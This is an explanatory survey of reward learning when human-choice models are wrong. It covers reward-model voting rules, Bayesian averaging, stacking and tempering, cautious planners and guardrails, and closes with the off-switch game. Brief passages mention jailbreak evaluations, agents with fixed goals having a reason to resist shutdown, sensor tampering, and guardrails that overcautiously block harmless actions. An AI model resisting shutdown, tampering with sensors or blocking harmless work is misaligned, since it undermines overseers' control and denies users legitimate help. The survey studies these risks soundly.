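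The average is open to dispute, because it assumes that one user's points are comparable with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from what the majority prefers. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can represent any set of scores.

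For example, let 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and let 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although A beats each of the others in a direct vote. It predicts that raters will pick B over A 58% of the time, but they pick A 60% of the time. Without C, the model would rank A first, even though nobody ranks C above B.

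Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely rank B last, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and their favourite, A, wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective defines a collective decision rule, whether or not the developers meant to choose one.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution indicates disagreement, not epistemic uncertainty, so it can stay wide even with unlimited data. They tested the method on pairs of answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each pair. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data,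 compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Another version of their method, which scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, did so 13% of the time. This version was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model.

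### One label for each pair

To get a fitted gap of 1.39 for the Pell Grant, many users must compare the same two answers. If a dataset contains each pair only once, the winner appears to win 100% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. If nothing else limits the scores, gradient descent keeps widening the gap. With a training loss of log(1 + exp(−gap)) and a step size of 1, the gap reaches about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 9.2 after 10,000.

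*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) explains how an overestimated reward gap between two answers affects a language model. Under the usual KL penalty with coefficient λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the answers by exp(gap/λ). If raters would split 80:20 and λ is 1, the odds of the preferred answer should rise by a factor of 4, but a gap of 9.2 raises them by a factor of about 10,000. As the gap grows without limit, the other answer's probability goes to zero for any value of λ, so the penalty no longer keeps the model near its reference.

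Their alternative, identity preference optimisation, scores an answer by its probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. A single label moves the log-odds towards a finite target of 1/(2λ). For λ = 1, reaching that target multiplies the winner's odds by 1.65. An answer's average probability of winning is also its Borda count, so this method keeps the gaps from growing without limit but retains a similar voting rule.

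*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) changes the labels rather than the reward model. Each label starts at 0 or 1, and after each pass through the data it moves part of the way towards the probability that the model predicts. Training then stops widening the gap between the two scores in a pair when there is little evidence about which option is preferred.

A prior also keeps the gap between the two scores finite. If the scores have independent normal priors with standard deviation 1, the most probable gap after one label is 0.67. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, equivalent to such a prior, to guarantee that their training loss has a minimum.

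### Changing how raters choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to make people's choices fit the model instead. In one experiment with the driving game, they taught some raters to compare clips by total points and others to compare them by how far each clip fell short of the best possible play. Both groups' choices fitted the intended model better than those of a control group without this training (p < 0.01).

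The benefits did not always carry over to a new game. Training raters to add up points in one game still affected how they judged clips from another, but training them to judge the quality of play did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the second rule, which is harder, tired people out.

A closer fit also didn't guarantee a better reward function. In the original game, the learner more often recovered a reward function that led to near-optimal driving when its data came from raters who had learned to judge the quality of play. The raters who had learned to add up points also followed their rule closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

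## Do averaging, stacking and tempering prevent false certainty?

Training raters makes people fit the model better. Statisticians have mostly worked from the other end: they accept that the model is wrong and change how a learner weighs its hypotheses. Their starting point is Bayesian model averaging, in which every hypothesis contributes to a prediction in proportion to its posterior probability:

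P(next choice | data) = Σ P(H | data) · P(next choice | H), summed over the hypotheses H

After seeing one pick of the brief answer, the assistant assigns a weight of 35% to a strong liking for brevity, 60% to indifference and 5% to a strong dislike. Under these hypotheses, the probabilities of another brief pick are 88%, 50% and 12%, and their weighted average is 62%.

### What averaging guarantees

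A common way to grade a prediction is the log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, where scores closer to zero are better. If the user picks the brief answer 62% of the time, the averaged prediction scores −0.67 on average, compared with −0.69 for indifference alone and −0.89 for a strong liking. The averaged prediction's advantage over any single hypothesis equals the KL divergence between their predictions, which is never negative, so no hypothesis can score better on average. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) credit this result to Madigan and Raftery.

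But this comparison assumes that the learner's own averaged prediction is the truth. If the user strongly likes brevity, they pick the brief answer 88% of the time, and the first hypothesis scores better than the average. Averaging gives the best expected score when the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, as long as one of them is true and the prior is right.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) report in *Bayesian model averaging* that averaging also improved predictions of new data in their examples, which were real problems. They warn that analysts who select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data become overconfident and take more risk than they realise.

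### How averaging turns into selection

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes averaging as "soft model selection". Averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight across several only because there are too few data to identify the right one. As data accumulate, the weight moves to a single hypothesis even if none of them is true. Given two classifiers with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, averaging would eventually put all its weight on the second.

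In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles, and each hypothesis is one of the circles. An equal vote among the three always classifies points correctly. Averaging instead puts more and more weight on the circle that fits slightly best, so its accuracy falls as the training set grows.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar case, with measurements centred on 3.4 and eight models centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Each measurement adds 0.1 on average to the log odds of 3 over 4, so about 46 measurements make the learner 99% sure of 3. When Yao and colleagues added extra copies of the model centred on 4, averaging gave that model more weight and predicted worse. A list of reward hypotheses with many near-copies has the same problem, because the extra copies give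 a hypothesis more prior weight.

Minka proposes applying Bayes' rule to combinations of the hypotheses, to infer which combination generated the data. This would help with the indifferent person, who picks A half the time while the learner's two hypotheses predict 60% and 40%. An even mixture of the two predicts 50%, so the candidates now include the truth. But fitting such mixtures can be slow. In one simulation by Yao and colleagues, fitting a mixture took about 30 times as long as stacking, a simpler way to combine models, and the mixture predicted less well.

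### Choosing weights by held-out prediction

Stacking fits each model separately, then looks for the weights w that best predict choices the models haven't seen. The weights cannot be negative, must sum to 1, and maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · P(cᵢ | all choices except cᵢ, Hₖ)

For the indifferent person, a mixture with weight w on the first hypothesis predicts A with probability 0.4 + 0.2w. If the person picks A in 506 of 1,000 comparisons, the best w is 0.53, but Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of more than 99%.

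With very little data, stacking can do worse than Bayes' rule. Six picks of A in ten comparisons match the first hypothesis exactly, so stacking gives it all the weight. After ten comparisons, stacking gives one hypothesis all the weight in 75% of runs. Bayes' rule cannot reach even 99% by then, because that requires a lead of 12 picks. Yao and colleagues also found stacking unstable in very small samples.

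Leaving out each choice in turn would mean refitting every model n times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight its posterior samples to approximate leaving a choice out, refitting only where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is poor. They found this approach unreliable with fewer than five data points per parameter, which is a serious limit for neural reward models. Reichelt and colleagues can use a separate validation set instead, which makes finding the weights a small optimisation problem that takes little compute.

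Yao and colleagues tested stacking on 15 regressions that each used only one of the 15 relevant variables, so none was correct. Stacking gave the best predictions at almost every sample size from 5 to 200. They also applied it to the real choices of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to one flexible model of which households switched to a safer well. It also gave a simple logistic regression a weight of 0.09, which reduced an implausible dip in the flexible model's curve at short distances.

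Reichelt and colleagues explain that a stacking weight estimates the chance that a new data point comes from a given model, while a posterior probability estimates the chance that the model generated all the data. A weight of 0.53 on "prefers A" therefore describes a mixture that predicts well, not a 53% chance that the person prefers A.

### Giving the evidence less weight

A tempered posterior keeps the meaning of a posterior but weakens the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

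P_η(r | data) ∝ P(data | r)^η × P(r)

At η = 1, tempering is the same as Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Tempering needs no extra computation once η is set.

The right exponent can exactly correct some errors. A rater who repeats each answer four times makes the posterior half as wide as it should be, and η = 0.25 restores its width. If the learner assumes β = 5 when people choose with β = 1, η = 0.2 restores the correct odds between a one-point preference for brief answers and a one-point preference for long ones. But Jewson notes that a single exponent cannot in general correct every parameter. If the rater repeats answers about tone but judges accuracy afresh each time, η = 0.25 corrects the posterior for tone but makes the posterior for accuracy twice as wide as it should be.

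For the indifferent person, a tempering exponent of 0.1 raises the lead needed for 99% certainty from 12 picks to 114. After 1,000 comparisons, fewer than 0.1% of runs reach that lead, compared with 73% without tempering. But tempering also slows learning when the preference is real. If the person actually picks A 60% of the time, the learner needs about 570 comparisons to become 99% sure, instead of 57. Tempering also only delays false certainty, because the lead produced by chance keeps growing with more comparisons. By 100,000 comparisons, 72% of runs are more than 99% certain.

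Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, let the data choose the exponent. (This is the longer first version of their paper on regressions with uneven noise.) Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries several exponents. For each one it goes through the data in order, computes a tempered posterior from the points so far, and scores the next point. It keeps the η that minimises

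Σᵢ E[−log P(cᵢ | r)], with r drawn from P_η(r | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Because the expectation is outside the logarithm, SafeBayes scores each hypothesis separately. If the posterior is spread over hypotheses that predict badly on their own, it scores poorly even when their average predicts well.

In their regression experiment, a coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both were zero. The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. Yet with 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, ordinary Bayesian averaging overfitted the noise. It did well when they removed the points at (0, 0). With those points included, SafeBayes selected an exponent of about 0.4 and also did well.

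In a related experiment, learning the exponent by Bayes' rule did not weaken the evidence nearly enough, and choosing it by cross-validated log score also failed. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that their data are artificial and that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar trouble.

### An exponent that shrinks as data accumulate

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, treat the observed data as a slightly corrupted copy of ideal data that do follow the model. Ordinary updating assumes that the two are identical. Miller and Dunson assume only that the KL divergence between them is below some unknown threshold, which has an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered one with

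η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

With this exponent, n observations count as nα/(n + α), which never exceeds α. A designer who expects corruption to shift a rate near 50% by about ε can set α = 1/(2ε²).

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a fair coin that appears to land heads 51% of the time because the data are corrupted. With enough tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is unfair approaches 1. Under the coarsened posterior with α = 1,250, which allows for a shift of two percentage points, a fair coin remains more probable. If the rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, an unfair coin becomes more probable.

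For the indifferent person, α = 100 allows for a shift of about seven points. False certainty never affects more than about 3% of runs, and it disappears as comparisons accumulate. Learning a real 60% preference takes about 130 comparisons. But α = 100 also limits how confident the learner can become in a true hypothesis. If its two hypotheses predict 53% and 47%, and the first is exactly right, its credence in the first levels off at 67%.

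### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller test how much a posterior depends on the particular sample. They draw M observations at random, with replacement, from the N in the data, compute the posterior, and repeat this B times. The bagged posterior is the average:

P_bag(H | data) = (1/B) Σ_b P(H | resampled dataset b)

A lead that arose by chance often shrinks or reverses in the resampled data, which pulls the average away from 0 and 1. Huggins and Miller find that about 100 resamples are usually enough, and a computer can process them in parallel. They recommend M = N^0.95 by default, or N^0.75 when data are plentiful and the models are probably badly wrong.

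Huggins and Miller prove that if two wrong models fit equally well and each bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset (M = N), the bagged probability of either model is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across large datasets. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than the square root of N, the probability settles at one half. In another example, the better model's average lead is two standard deviations of the noise, and the ordinary posterior becomes certain of the worse model in about 1 dataset in 50. They give 7 in 100,000 as the chance that the bagged posterior puts the better model below 10%. Their formula gives about 5 in 10,000, which is still a large improvement over the ordinary posterior.

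The table compares how the methods handle the indifferent person. The fourth column uses the earlier decision, where the agent cannot ask and abandons the safe action once its credence in either hypothesis exceeds 80%.

| Method | Over 99% sure after 1,000 comparisons | Over 99% sure after 100,000 | Drops the safe action after 1,000 | Comparisons to learn a real 60% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
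| Bayes' rule | 73% | 97% | 92% | 57 |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 72% | 27% | 570 |
| Coarsened, α = 100 | Under 0.1% | 0% | 24% | 130 |
| Bagged, M = N^0.95 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 30% | 190 |

Averaging, stacking and tempering each nearly eliminate extreme certainty after 1,000 comparisons. But an agent that needs only 80% certainty to act still makes the mistake in about a quarter of runs or more.

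### Why a spread of hypotheses predicts better

SafeBayes tries to make the posterior concentrate on the best single hypothesis. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that this concentration is the main reason why Bayesian predictions suffer when every model is wrong. Let L(r) be the expected loss, −log P(c | r), of hypothesis r on a new choice c, and let ρ be any distribution over hypotheses. Masegosa proves that

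loss of the averaged prediction ≤ E_ρ[L(r)] − V(ρ)

where V(ρ) = E_c[ Var_ρ(P(c | r)) / (2 · max_r P(c | r)²) ]

V measures the diversity of the hypotheses' predictions. Each of the two hypotheses about the indifferent person has an expected loss of 0.714. An even mixture has a V of 0.014, so its loss cannot exceed 0.700, and its actual loss is 0.693. An uneven mixture has the same average loss but a smaller V.

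The objective behind the ordinary posterior doesn't reward diversity, so with enough data the weight goes to the hypothesis with the lowest loss. This is harmless if that hypothesis is exactly right, because no mixture can predict better. When every hypothesis is wrong, a mixture may predict better than any of them. Masegosa's method looks for such a mixture by adding an estimate of V to the objective.

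The resulting spread is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. In Masegosa's illustration, a linear model assumes less noise than the data contain, and the method spreads out the line's intercept to make the averaged prediction noisier. More data would not remove this spread, because the model would still assume too little noise. A reward learner that treated this spread as epistemic uncertainty could keep asking questions without ever becoming more certain.

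### Repairs tried on human preferences

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from outside reward learning. Yao and colleagues tested stacking on regressions and simulated data, Miller and Dunson tested coarsening on time series and mixture models, and Huggins and Miller tested bagging on regressions and evolutionary trees. None of them tested a reward learner, and neither did Grünwald and van Ommen in their experiments with SafeBayes.

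Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, do work with preference data. They attach several adapters, small sets of trainable parameters, to one frozen language model and train them together as a "Rényi ensemble". Their loss for an answer y to a prompt x is

−(1/α) log [average over the adapters of P(y | x)^α]

This α runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to Miller and Dunson's α. Near 0, the loss favours adapters that each fit all the data reasonably well. At 1, only the averaged prediction matters, so an adapter can specialise. Each training example most influences the adapters that already fit it best.

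In the paper's numerical example, a generalist gives each of two observations a probability of 0.3. Two specialists each give 0.9 to a different observation and 0.01 to the other. An ordinary posterior favours the generalist, because 0.3 × 0.3 is ten times 0.9 × 0.01. At α = 1, the specialists are favoured, because their average probability for each observation is 0.455, which is higher than the generalist's 0.3. The switch happens at an α of about 0.56.

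If raters fall into two opposing camps, an ensemble of adapters could learn one that favours brevity and another that favours detail. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues call the spread caused by conflicting data epistemic uncertainty, but that term doesn't suit disagreement between people.

Some reward learners already use something close to these repairs. Bobu and colleagues' robot, which infers β along with the reward function, can give its evidence less weight, much as tempering does. Reward model ensembles usually weight their members equally. Reichelt and colleagues found that equal weights sometimes predict better than Bayesian ones, but warn that equal weights can also do very badly. Bagging would be harder to adopt, since a hundred resamples would mean training a hundred reward models.

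### Better predictions and worse decisions

A repair that improves predictions may not improve decisions. In the earlier chatbot example, where only 1% of comparisons were about safety, Bayes' rule moved all the probability to r₂, which ranked the dangerous answer higher, and away from r₁, which ranked the safe one higher.

Tempering with η = 0.1 would still leave odds of almost 50,000 to one in favour of r₂ after 10,000 comparisons. Bagging wouldn't help either, because r₂'s lead is more than four times the sampling noise, so almost every resampled dataset favours it.

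Stacking does better, with a weight of 0.29 on r₁. The weighted mean reward then favours the safe answer by 0.16 points, although raters prefer it by almost three points. If only 0.5% of comparisons were about safety, the weight on r₁ would fall to 0.18 and the dangerous answer would score higher. Stacking maximises the average score over all comparisons, so a rare kind of comparison has little influence, however important it is.

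Grünwald and van Ommen describe a similar conflict, in which the averaged prediction has a better log score than the best single model but a worse squared error. This can happen when the posterior fails to concentrate, and the good log score causes the worse squared error. They consider ordinary Bayesian averaging fine when only the log score matters, and recommend SafeBayes for the other tasks they study.

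Held-out choices also cannot separate hypotheses that predict every comparison equally well. If accuracy and citations always occur together, for example, the hypothesis that people prefer accuracy can predict the same choices as the hypothesis that they prefer citations. Every set of stacking weights then gets the same score, so stacking has no basis for choosing among them.

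## What have planners gained from using the whole posterior?

When human choices cannot distinguish between two reward hypotheses, a planner can still avoid actions that would be terrible under either one. Doing so requires the whole posterior, not just the mean. Most tests of this idea have used small simulations.

### Terrain that the designer forgot

Designers who write a reward function by hand usually check it in a few training environments. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write functions that make a robot behave well in training:

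P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a candidate for the set the designer intended. φ̃ lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot encounters in training when it optimises w̃. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with those reward functions as the options.

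If the training map has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function the designer writes. The likelihood then doesn't depend on the lava weight, so the posterior over that weight is the same as the prior. Even overestimating β can't make the robot falsely certain about lava.

Suppose the prior gives equal odds to lava being worth +10, 0 or −10 points per square, and crossing one lava square saves 4 points. The mean value of lava is 0, so a robot that plans with the mean crosses it, while a robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour because crossing could lose it 10 points.

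Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a worst-case planner on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. It entered lava less often than a planner that maximised the written reward. In one version, two sensors always agreed during training, and the written reward used only one of them. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The worst-case planner went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

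In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. Caution still worked well when the written reward was a direct function of these measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The experiments didn't include a robot that planned with the posterior mean, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from inferring a posterior and how much came from caution. They also used simulated designers.

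### Two details that change what caution means

The worst-case planner works with a finite sample of reward functions from the posterior. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the worst value in such a sample lies near a low percentile of the full distribution, on average the 5th with 19 samples. Drawing more samples lowers that percentile and makes the planner more cautious.

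The planner can use the worst sampled reward function for a whole route or for each step separately. Suppose one sample assigns −10 to lava and +10 to swamp, and another reverses the two. A route across one square of each totals 0 under both samples, so a whole-route planner treats it as harmless. A step-by-step planner takes −10 for each square and scores the route −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust, probably because it doesn't need a single sample that assigns low rewards to every terrain.

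Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis can change which hypothesis is the worst case, even though it never changes which plan has the best average. The planner that did best in their comparison measured each route against typical behaviour in training. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

### Gains from the posterior mean

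Ratner and colleagues obtained their large gains using the posterior mean, without any caution. To find out how much of the gain came from having people write a separate reward function for each environment, they also applied the same inference to a single reward function written for all the environments. This reduced the loss, but separate functions still did significantly better, in a grid world with 30 participants and on a simulated robot arm with 60.

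Separate reward functions helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When each contained two or all five, the two methods performed about the same.

The posterior mean was probably enough because the tests used familiar features in new arrangements. For terrain that was in none of the training maps, it would have been no better than the prior mean.

### How cautious should a planner be?

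Guarding against the single worst hypothesis can make a robot useless, while planning with the mean ignores rare disasters. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise called BROIL. It chooses the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior and ψ measures how well the policy does under it. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average over the worst 1 − α of the distribution. With α = 0.95, it is the average over the worst 5%. The weight λ runs from 0, which considers only the bad cases, to 1, which gives the same policy as the posterior mean.

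In the earlier example, action A was worth 10 under H1 and −20 under H2, and the safe action was worth 4 under both. If the agent's credence in H1 is 0.9, A has a mean of 7 and a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.95. The BROIL score of A is therefore 27λ − 20, and the agent takes A only if λ exceeds 0.89.

This kind of caution depends on the posterior being right. Once the credence in H1 passes 0.99, H2 makes up less than a fifth of the worst 5%, the CVaR of A rises above 4, and the agent takes A whatever the value of λ. An agent that plans with the mean switches to A at a credence of 0.8, so BROIL protects against moderate overconfidence but not against a posterior that has collapsed.

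Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory problem in which a machine ages through four states. Leaving the machine alone is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. At λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts. As λ falls, it sometimes replaces them, and at λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest state. Giving up a little average reward greatly improved the worst 1% of cases.

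BROIL was then given one demonstration of a route that avoided red squares, which didn't show what to do in another part of the map. At λ = 1 the policy took a shortcut through red. At λ = 0 the result depended on ψ. When ψ was the reward relative to the demonstrator's, the policy avoided red completely. When ψ was the total reward, it still crossed one red square, because under some hypotheses the penalty for white squares was nearly as large as for red ones, and a longer route crossed more white squares.

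BROIL did better than maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method, on average and in the bad cases. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL optimised against, not on a known true reward. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL traded off average and bad cases efficiently, but it doesn't show that the posterior contained the right bad cases.

Computing the policy is fairly easy, and took about two minutes on a laptop for a map with 3,600 squares. Obtaining the posterior is harder, because the sampler has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it tries. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts BROIL to reinforcement learning and uses a faster method to infer the posterior from preferences between demonstrations.

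### A test on preference data

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies conditional value at risk to a fixed set of comparisons, in which some behaviours appear many times and others few. For each behaviour, the method learns a beta distribution over its chance of beating the average behaviour. The distribution's two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. Three wins and one loss give a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, while 75 wins and 25 losses give the same mean but a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

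This distribution serves as a prior when the method trains a reward model that outputs a mean and a spread. A planner then maximises the CVaR of the total reward. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal, with a region of random disturbances in the middle of the route:

| Method | Average reward | Average over the worst 10% of episodes | Average steps in the risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
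| Single reward model, no caution | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Five reward models, cautious | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 |
| New reward model, no caution | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| New reward model, cautious | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

With the new reward model, caution lowered the average reward by 128 points but improved the worst episodes by 420. A swimming robot showed the same pattern. In one of three simpler mazes, the results varied too much for a firm conclusion. Over four runs, the cautious method's worst episodes averaged −17, with a standard deviation of 59.

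The experiment's design favoured caution. Xu and colleagues generated the preferences from the true rewards and the number of steps each robot spent in the risky region. The disturbances also made behaviour there more varied, so each example appeared in fewer comparisons. The design therefore made unfamiliar behaviour dangerous. If the rarely compared routes had been the good ones, the same method would have avoided them.

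### Combining sources that disagree

A planner may also infer two conflicting rewards, each with high confidence, from different sources of evidence. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. At least one of the models used to infer rewards from her words and habits must be wrong.

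Bayes' rule can handle conflicting sources badly. Suppose two sources each report the weight of a feature with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and the prior is flat. If the sources report 0 and 100, the posterior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This is as narrow as if the sources had agreed, and it almost rules out both reported values.

Keeping only the two reported reward functions is also too narrow. In another example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which an assistant interprets as valuing an hour at $9. Her past bookings suggest that she values it at only $0.11. There are four flights:

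| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | More than $3 |

An assistant that kept only the two reported values would be certain that either the cheapest or the fastest flight was best for Alice. If her true preference lies somewhere between what she says and what she usually does, the assistant should also consider the other two flights.

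Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which turns two reward functions into a distribution over reward functions. It simulates some behaviour from an agent that optimises the first function and some from an agent that optimises the second, then uses IRL to find one reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives the distribution. They prove that optimising any function in it earns at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two originals, if the agent plans with the same amount of noise.

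MIRD can miss intermediate trade-offs when the sources conflict on several features. A variant, MIRD-IF, also uses behaviour from every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. This covers those trade-offs, but with 20 conflicting features there are about a million such functions.

The wider distribution isn't always better. In a simulated kitchen, one source gave cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, and the other reversed them. Both gave pasta 1. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast. If one source is entirely right, the agent should make dough. If each source is wrong about one food, Alice may want only pasta, and the agent should keep the flour. Planners that allowed for errors in individual weights kept the flour, and MIRD made the dough. The right choice depends on how the sources went wrong, and the agent can't tell that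 from the two reward functions.

### Rejecting actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a posterior to block actions instead of choosing them. Each hypothesis is a theory of how the world works, and gives every action a probability of harm. The guardrail considers the most pessimistic plausible theory. A theory τ is plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable theories. The bound is

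P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | action, τ), taken over the plausible theories τ

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and under them an action has a 0.1%, 1% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The posterior-weighted average is about 2%. With α = 0.05, only the first two theories are plausible and the bound is 1%. With α = 0.01, the third theory is also plausible and the bound is 90%.

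The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that the probability of the true theory's posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. The bound holds even if the agent's actions influence the data, but the true theory must be on the list and the posterior must be exact.

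Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions and 1,024 candidate reward functions. Any action whose reward exceeded a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so safety conflicted with reward. To guarantee the bound with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.00005.

In 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail blocked almost every action when α was small, so explosions and rewards were both low. When α was near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the average harm probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore does not clearly support replacing the average with the worst plausible theory.

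*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a guardrail as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty but would not pursue goals in the world.

### Does caution forbid everything useful?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. This excess caution gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows. If each of 50 plausible hypotheses independently flagged a random 10% of harmless actions as harmful, only 0.5% of those actions would be flagged by none of them. Real hypotheses overlap in what they flag, so the figure would usually be higher.

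More evidence can eliminate many false alarms, but not those from theories that predict the same observations and differ only about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour so that the guardrail has evidence about which actions are safe.

Some of these indistinguishable theories are worth keeping. One theory might define harm as actual damage, and another as damage that the sensors record. While the sensors work, no observation favours either. If both remain plausible, and tampering with the sensors is harmful under the first, the guardrail blocks the tampering.

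A designer can reduce caution by raising λ in BROIL or α in the guardrail, but neither change helps the agent learn whether the unfamiliar terrain is lava or gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### What if the true hypothesis is missing?

A cautious planner can only guard against harms that some hypothesis in its posterior predicts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would match what the designer wants, so the robot's posterior would not contain a good approximation of the intended reward.

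For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result still applies if the theories closest to the truth replace the true one. But the closest theory may be wrong about harm. In the earlier chatbot example, the learner became certain of r₂, which ranked a dangerous answer above a safe one. After 10,000 comparisons, r₁, which ranked the safe answer higher, had a posterior probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, too low to count as plausible at any practical value of α.

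Tempering with η = 0.1 raises the probability of r₁ to about 1 in 50,000. A guardrail with α = 0.00001 would then keep r₁ and could block the dangerous answer. It would also keep any equally probable hypothesis that gives a false alarm. If every hypothesis on the list ranked the dangerous answer higher, neither tempering nor a smaller α would help.

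## Does an uncertain agent ask and accept correction?

A robot that meets unfamiliar terrain could ask its designer about it, and a designer who sees the robot heading for lava could switch it off. These safeguards work only if the robot has a reason to ask and to leave the switch alone. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that uncertainty about the reward can give an agent a reason to accept correction instead.

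### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person.

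A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Without waiting, the best the robot can expect is E[U] or 0, whichever is higher. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

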